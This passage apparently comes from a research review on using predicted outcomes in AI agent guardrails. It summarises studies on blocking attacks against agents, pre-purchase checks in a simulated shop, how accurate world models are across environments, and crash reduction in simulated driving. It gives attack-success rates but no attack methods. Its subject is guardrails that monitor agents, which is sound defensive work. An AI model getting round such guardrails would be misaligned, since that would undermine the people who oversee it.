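Zhao and colleagues tested four agent models on two benchmarks, with one style of prompt for the gate. They did not test a compact predictor trained on examples of harmful runs, such as DreamGuard by Lin and colleagues. Nobody seems to have repeated the tests yet, but several other experiments have found clear benefits from prediction.

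Xiong and colleagues made the comparison missing from Zhao's tests. They trained one version of their guardrail, Vanguard, to predict how a run would continue and another without that training, and both could stop the agent. Across three benchmarks, attacks succeeded an average of 7.2% of the time with the version trained to predict and 14.9% with the other. The version trained to predict also let agents complete more harmless tasks (68.0% against 52.6%). This is the best evidence here that prediction itself can make a guardrail safer, though it comes from the system's developers. Even when they gave Vanguard a summary of what really happened next, attacks succeeded 5.2% of the time, so better forecasts alone would not have stopped every attack.

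Prediction can also help an agent avoid a single irreversible mistake. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) tested this in a simulated online shop, where the task ends as soon as the agent buys something. Before each purchase, a world model trained on recorded shopping runs predicted whether the purchase would meet the customer's request. If not, the agent continued shopping. With up to two checks per task, all seven agents bought the right product more often, by 1 to 15.6 percentage points. Allowing 50 checks was often less effective than allowing two or four, probably in part because the world model can wrongly approve a purchase at each extra check.

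The accuracy of such predictions depends heavily on the environment. After training, the same small language model predicted the exact next state 99.9% of the time in a text-based household game, 79% in the shop and 49% on a benchmark of software tools. In the shop, search results were the hardest part to predict. When the simulation started from real search results, plans that GPT-4o made inside it worked almost as well in the actual shop as GPT-4o's normal attempts. Without real search results, the plans worked only 56% as well as those attempts. Agents that use many different tools should therefore give their world model as much live data as possible.

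The largest improvement comes from simulated driving. In *Jev with Foresight* (2026), Qu, Chen and Labi used a language-based model that chooses among up to five manoeuvres, such as changing lanes or slowing down. The model crashed in 26.0% of drives when it received only a description of the traffic, compared with 2.4% when it also received the predicted consequences of every manoeuvre over the next two seconds, such as "COLLISION within 1.5 s".

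The predictions didn't have to be sophisticated. When the software assumed that other vehicles would keep their speed and direction, the collision rate was 2.8%. The improvement came mostly from working out the consequences of each option and stating them plainly so the model could compare them. Driving suits this approach because there are few options and everyone agrees that a collision is bad. A software agent has far more options, but a guardrail could still state the consequences of the most likely ones, such as sharing a file with one colleague, the whole company or the public.
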